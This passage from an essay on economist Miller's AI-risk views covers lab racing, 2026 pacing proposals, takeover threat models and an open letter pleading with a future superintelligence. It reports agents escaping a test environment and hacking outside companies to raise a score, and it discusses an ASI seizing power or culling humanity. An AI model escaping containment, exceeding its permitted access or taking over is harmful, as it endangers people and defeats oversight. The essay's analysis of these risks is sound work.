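If nobody stops the race, AI might still help researchers solve alignment before it becomes too dangerous. Miller noted that OpenAI had some success using GPT-4 to interpret its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. But he expected AI to help capability research more, because far more money and talent go into it, so using AI for both could reduce humanity's chance of survival. He also argued that an ASI friendly to humans is a narrower target than an ASI of any kind, so new tools are more likely to help build an ASI of any kind than a friendly one.

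The second argument is weaker than the first, because a narrow target may still be easier to reach if AI is good at the work involved, as Miller concedes it could be. The division of money and talent is a stronger reason for concern, but governments could change it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists a minimum share of computing power for safety work among its options for slowing American AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz finds the idea attractive in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026).

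### The pacing proposals of 2026

An incident close to the alarm Miller had imagined occurred in July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

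A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They explained the race much as Miller had, writing that each company and country is ["under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..."] (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

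Some of them also resemble his worried employee. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the statement, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%. (People can of course work at a lab in order to make its models safer.)

The statement's signatories want the US government to help prepare ways of coordinating later, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had gone further in June, calling for a global agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, has also called for binding regulation, with technical testing modelled on the rules for aircraft.

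Miller doesn't seem to have commented on any of this. It supports his account of the labs' incentives but counts somewhat against his pessimism about coordination, since he hadn't expected even the discovery of new obstacles to alignment to slow the race much. Public support for an agreement is still far short of a binding agreement.

In August 2026 the policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, proposed a more practical version of Miller's collusion idea, an industry consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law. It would pay for independent evaluators, monitor how labs use their models internally, and enforce coordinated delays. These provisions address the problem of cheating, which Miller's version left open. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to establish a mutually agreed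 pacing framework immediately.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also gives the idea some formal support. It models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to cause doom but delays it. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

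This is close to the market failure Miller described, but without his assumption that ASI is inherently safe or unsafe. The economists also find that consolidation and devices that commit firms to an agreement can help in some circumstances, which favours a version of his remedy. But we can't determine from a model whether today's labs are in those circumstances.

The results give less support to the plutonium analogy. In the model, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on how many firms are competing. Chip controls could therefore delay AGI without making it safer. A cautious government laboratory could help, contrary to the LessWrong reader's fear that state involvement would only speed things up.

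None of these schemes deals fully with competition between countries. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in August 2026 that an AI regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Hammond's plan leaves China for later, on the grounds that American companies must first solve the problem among themselves. Miller used China as his example of this difficulty in 2015. A great deal of money is also at stake, as Axios puts the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

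The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further than the proposals for coordination and rejects the reasoning that keeps each lab in the race. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Irving says it is no longer rational for anyone at a frontier lab to do capability research. He argues that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation is so dangerous and because one lab or person stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He adds that this depends on how great the danger is. In the invented example, Irving would put q well above the threshold, while Miller's racing lab treats it as zero. Mowshowitz wasn't ready to agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

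## What does he think could save humanity if AI is not slowed?

If nobody slows AI, Miller's main hope is that an ASI with no concern for people will find it useful to keep them alive. His estimate of a 10 to 40% chance of survival rests largely on this. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us* he mentions one other hope, that training an AI to give agreeable answers will also happen to give it human values. If that works, he writes, people may be characters in a computer simulation with the "difficulty level set to easy".

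### Would superintelligences respect property?

Miller's argument begins with a point of Robin Hanson's, which he had reported on page 148 of *Singularity Rising*. People don't murder rich pensioners for their money, although many pensioners are too frail to defend it. Morality is part of the reason, but everyone who benefits from markets also benefits from secure property, and robbing the weak would make all property less secure. (Miller admits that people do sometimes exploit wealthy people with dementia.)

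He and Hanson discussed how this might apply to ASIs on a podcast in April 2023, and Miller developed the idea in his essay the following month. If there are several ASIs of unequal strength and none can predict which alliances will form, any of them might one day be the weak one. If the strong ones kill people and take what they own, they set a precedent that the strong may rob the weak. An ASI that fears being robbed in turn may prefer to leave people alone.

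An ASI would also give up little by leaving people their property, because people need only a tiny fraction of the resources in the observable universe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that everything people own is worth a billionth of what the ASI expects to own. Robbing them would then benefit the ASI only if the precedent raised its own chance of losing everything by less than one in a billion.

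But the precedent may not raise that chance at all. Unlike young people, who expect to become pensioners, ASIs don't expect to become human. They could agree to respect one another's property but not people's, much as people respect each other's property but don't give cattle property rights. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Miller quotes, expects something like this. He argues that people can't join agreements between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

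Miller wants interpretability but also sees a danger in it. Ideally, people would learn to read an AI's inner workings before any AI could seize power. The worst case is that people never learn but ASIs do. The ASIs could then check one another's intentions and form binding alliances. They would have reason to exclude humans, who can't offer the same assurance and who need the Earth kept in a state that doesn't suit machines. Miller concludes that if people can't build ASIs they can read, they might need to build ones that even other ASIs can't read. A LessWrong reader doubted that anyone who failed at the first task could manage the second, and Miller replied that the reader might be right.

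His other economic argument is about prices. He cites "I, Pencil", Leonard Read's story about the countless people who help to make a pencil, none of whom could make one alone. They learn from prices what is scarce and what is worth producing. Miller argues that greater intelligence makes prices more useful, because it leads to more complicated activities, which are harder to coordinate. People plan better than chimpanzees, for example, but would still get more out of prices than chimpanzees could. He offers this as an economist's addition to what philosophers have written about ASI.

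This argument is a good reason to think that ASIs would trade, but a weaker reason to think they would trade with people. Miller concedes that ASIs could run markets without humanity, and that one dominant ASI might eliminate its rivals and not need a market. Even in the good case, he expects ASIs to control most resources, so people would lose most of what they could have had if they had slowed down and built ASIs that shared their values.

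The claim that an ASI would need few resources to keep people alive is also weaker than it seems. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the biosphere contains a lot of energy. Humanity's share of the universe is negligible, but an ASI would start on Earth, where people occupy much of what it could use first.

### A letter to the superintelligence

In March 2023, two months before the essay, Miller tried putting such arguments to the ASI itself. He published an open letter on LessWrong with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and the computer science student Alexander Miller. They asked a future superintelligence to spare humanity. They expected it to come across the letter before it had the power to destroy anyone, and invited readers to share copies to influence the training data of future AIs. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, had already drafted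 a similar message, and Miller had considered the idea in *Singularity Rising*.

The authors assumed that the ASI would neither love nor hate people, so they appealed mostly to its self-interest. It might later discover a use for humans, and keeping them alive would probably take fewer resources than bringing them back. Its apparent freedom to kill them might be a trap, much as armies have often pretended to retreat to draw an enemy into a reckless attack. Or it might be in a simulation that people had built to test whether it could be trusted.

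Other arguments concern the ASI's own goals and reputation. Training might have left it mistaken about what it wants. If it does want as many paperclips as possible, it could set the variable that counts them to infinity, consider its goal met and shut down. An ASI will also have to create other agents to work in distant places, where it can't fully control them. Sparing its own creators might help establish a norm that protects it from those agents. The authors also ask any ASI that believes it shares human values, but still plans to exterminate people, to check whether it has dropped a minus sign.

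They end by asking the ASI to come up with better arguments than theirs. This partly concedes the most obvious objection, raised by one reader, that a superintelligence would already know everything in the letter. Another reader thought the letter might instead work by affecting what an AI comes to value during training, although the odds were "very much against it".

A third reader replied in the role of an ASI with a worthless goal. It would keep people while it was unsure whether they were useful, but its top priority would be working out the best strategy, and it would eventually succeed. On this view, the option of keeping people has value only until then, so at most it protects them temporarily.

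Another worry was that survival might be worse than extinction. The authors ask for conditions no worse than those of 2023, but an ASI that keeps people alive in case they prove useful has no obvious reason to make their lives worth living.

In a long reply on LessWrong, also addressed to the AI, one user argued against sparing most of humanity. The user compared people to three-toed sloths, which conservationists can preserve without keeping a billion of them. The user wrote that a few thousand people in a space station would meet most of the needs the letter describes, and the AI could cut off their air if they rebelled. Billions of people on Earth would be more dangerous because they might build a rival AI. The user dismissed the warnings about traps and simulations as "religion, targeted at AI".

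The sloth comparison seriously weakens the letter, because most of the letter's arguments give an ASI a reason to keep some humans, but not all. The property argument is different because it protects owners rather than a species, and robbing most of the owners would still set the precedent. But it works only if ASIs count humans as owners. The reply's author doubted they would, since people would have nothing to sell that an AI couldn't make better itself.

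Chakrabarti (2025) reworked the letter to make it less centred on humans. In his version, he asks the ASI to protect the Earth's ecosystem as well, and suggests that human culture might be a useful source of ideas unlike the ASI's own. He calls markets useful but "extremely imperfect" and says that something like them may survive. He also addresses the worry about suffering more directly, by asking the AI not to "Replace" people, which he defines to include enslaving them or making them suffer much more than they do now. He describes the exercise as probably quixotic.

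### Help from aliens

Miller gives a 2.5% chance that aliens will save humanity, based partly on a guess about what they want. He reasons that if aliens are watching the Earth, they seem to like the universe as it is, because they haven't built enormous structures around stars, so they might stop people from creating a machine that would consume the galaxy.

The estimate depends even more on his 10% chance that any aliens are nearby, which many people would consider very high. If that chance were one in a thousand, the estimate would be 0.025%.

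Miller and Turchin returned to aliens in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025), which proposes using existing radio transmitters to tell other civilisations that the Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence could spread fastest by sending out signals containing instructions for building a copy of itself. The warning would tell aliens never to run or build anything sent from Earth unless they had verified that it was safe. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

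The plan might help even before any alien replies, because it makes a takeover less attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ASI values a successful takeover at 100, its own destruction at 0, and leaving people in charge at 60. It will attempt a takeover if the risk of destruction is below 40%. If warned aliens would slow its expansion and reduce the value of success to 80, it will attempt a takeover only if the risk is below 25%. The real effect would be much smaller, since the ASI would have to allow for the likelihood that nobody is listening.

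Readers doubted that a signal could reach anyone at the right time, because civilisations able to receive it but not yet wise enough to know the danger might last only a couple of centuries. The reply was that broadcasting is cheap and the potential benefit enormous. Miller and Turchin worried that advocating the plan would make the AI safety movement look strange.

### A simulation run by a paperclip maximizer

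In his 2023 essay Miller also considered whether the world is a simulation, since he thought it would be an odd coincidence to be alive just as people were about to create a superintelligence. He suggested that people might align it and then run many simulations of their triumph, which would be good news for anyone inside one. Or unaligned superintelligences might simulate civilisations like ours to learn what rivals they could meet in space, an idea he credited to Turchin. In that case, he wrote, "our fate appears sealed". He didn't say which was more likely.

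By April 2025 he had chosen the darker possibility. He and Turchin began *Our Reality* (2025) with the claim that the universe "is probably a computer simulation created by a paperclip maximizer". They argue as follows:

- People will probably create a paperclip maximizer, by which they mean any superintelligence with a goal that is worthless to humans.
- Humans are fairly typical of intelligent species, so others will often do the same.
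- Such a machine would want to know what rivals it will meet, so it would simulate many species on the verge of building one.
- People in these simulations would greatly outnumber people in unsimulated worlds, so anyone who seems to be living at such a time is probably in a simulation.

They think this also explains why the world contains so much suffering, since a paperclip maximizer wouldn't care about it. They think it explains why humanity is racing towards disaster too, because wiser species would produce a narrower range of ASIs, so a simulator would need fewer examples of them.

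The conclusion needs all four steps. If each has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that they all are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is too low to call the conclusion probable. The paper lists eight ways its argument could be wrong. For example, a paperclip maximizer might be able to predict its rivals without simulating anyone, or its simulations might contain no conscious people. The paper offers little new evidence that the conclusion is probable rather than just possible, beyond saying that recent progress in AI and other technology looks artificially fast.

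Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had suggested much the same idea on Twitter but didn't take it very seriously. When Miller asked why not, Miles answered that it rested on a lot of assumptions, and that he would act about the same whether or not he was in a simulation. Another reader pointed out that engineers simulate cars without modelling every molecule. A simulator that only wanted to know what kind of AI people would build could probably leave out details such as butterflies.

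If the theory is true, solving alignment may not save anyone. Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or restart once people lose control to an ASI or ensure they will never build one. It might also end if people guarantee they will build only a certain type of ASI. A reader suggested this is a new reason to pause AI, because the simulator would have to wait for its answer.

In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* (July 2025), Miller and Turchin ask the simulator to keep the world running and to make people more intelligent. They argue that humans could notice its blind spots, just as researchers found that adding one or two meaningless stones could make a champion Go program blunder. After his stroke, Miller had asked relatives to watch for mental lapses that he might miss, and he and Turchin suggest that humanity could do the same for a superintelligence.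 They also suggest that people could give it practice in negotiating with aliens.

Miller and Turchin would welcome a discreet sign that they are right, such as a large improvement in their wealth, health or intelligence. They also appeal to acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. People in another universe who had avoided building a paperclip maximizer might make some paperclips for this one if they predicted that it would treat its simulated humans well. If the AI must end the simulation, Miller and Turchin ask it first to tell them its goals and make them clever enough for one last appeal, and then to end the simulation painlessly.

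A reader pointed out that if the simulator wants to learn what people would do in the real world, it can't help them in any way that changes the course of history. It could perhaps improve a few people's lives in secret, but making all of humanity more intelligent would ruin the experiment.

### Quantum immortality

Miller's strangest argument is about what a doomer should conclude from having survived. It depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes this as the view that every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in a different branch of reality. Believers in quantum immortality add that a person will always find themselves alive, because there is always some branch in which they survive.

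In *Quantum Immortality* (2024), Miller and Turchin imagine someone who guesses the tenth digit of π before going to sleep. During the night, a quantum process flips seven coins. The sleeper lives only if the guess was right (a 10% chance) or all seven coins land heads (a 1 in 128 chance). What should a survivor believe about the guess?

A reader calculated that a survivor has about a 93% chance of having guessed correctly. A correct guess accounts for 0.1 of all cases, and a wrong guess followed by seven heads accounts for 0.9 × 1/128, or about 0.007, so the chance is 0.1 ÷ 0.107. This confidence is unsurprising once the sleeper wakes up. But someone who believes in quantum immortality is sure of waking up, and so could apparently be 93% confident of the guess before going to sleep, with no new information about π.

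The alternative reasoning starts from the fact that the digit is the same in every branch, while the coins can fall differently from one branch to another. If the guess is wrong, which is 90% likely, a person who is certain to survive must do so through the coins. The guess therefore still has only a 10% chance of being right.

For the doomer, the correct guess becomes a 10% chance that AI isn't so dangerous, and the seven heads become a 1 in 128 chance that humanity survives by extraordinary luck. Ordinary updating then makes it about 93% likely that a surviving doomer was wrong. Both inputs are hypothetical, not Miller's forecasts.

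The authors describe three responses: stop estimating such probabilities, accept the 93% before the event, or expect the present to contain unlikely events that will help one survive. A war over Taiwan could be one such event, because it might cut the supply of AI chips. The choice of response could also affect investments, because shares in AI companies could do very well if doomers are right about how powerful AI will become but survive by luck.

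Miller suggested the thought experiment, but the authors say that most of the paper after it, including the discussion of Taiwan, is Turchin's work. The journal version (Turchin and Miller, 2025) lists Turchin first. Both authors give quantum immortality a high chance of being true. Several readers rejected the idea outright, including one who argued that "when you die, you die".

Even if it is true, it can preserve a person's expectation of waking up without saving many people. In the example, if AI is as dangerous as doomers fear, humanity dies in 127 of every 128 branches. Luck raises humanity's overall chance of survival only from 10% to 10.7%, the same as if there were just one world.
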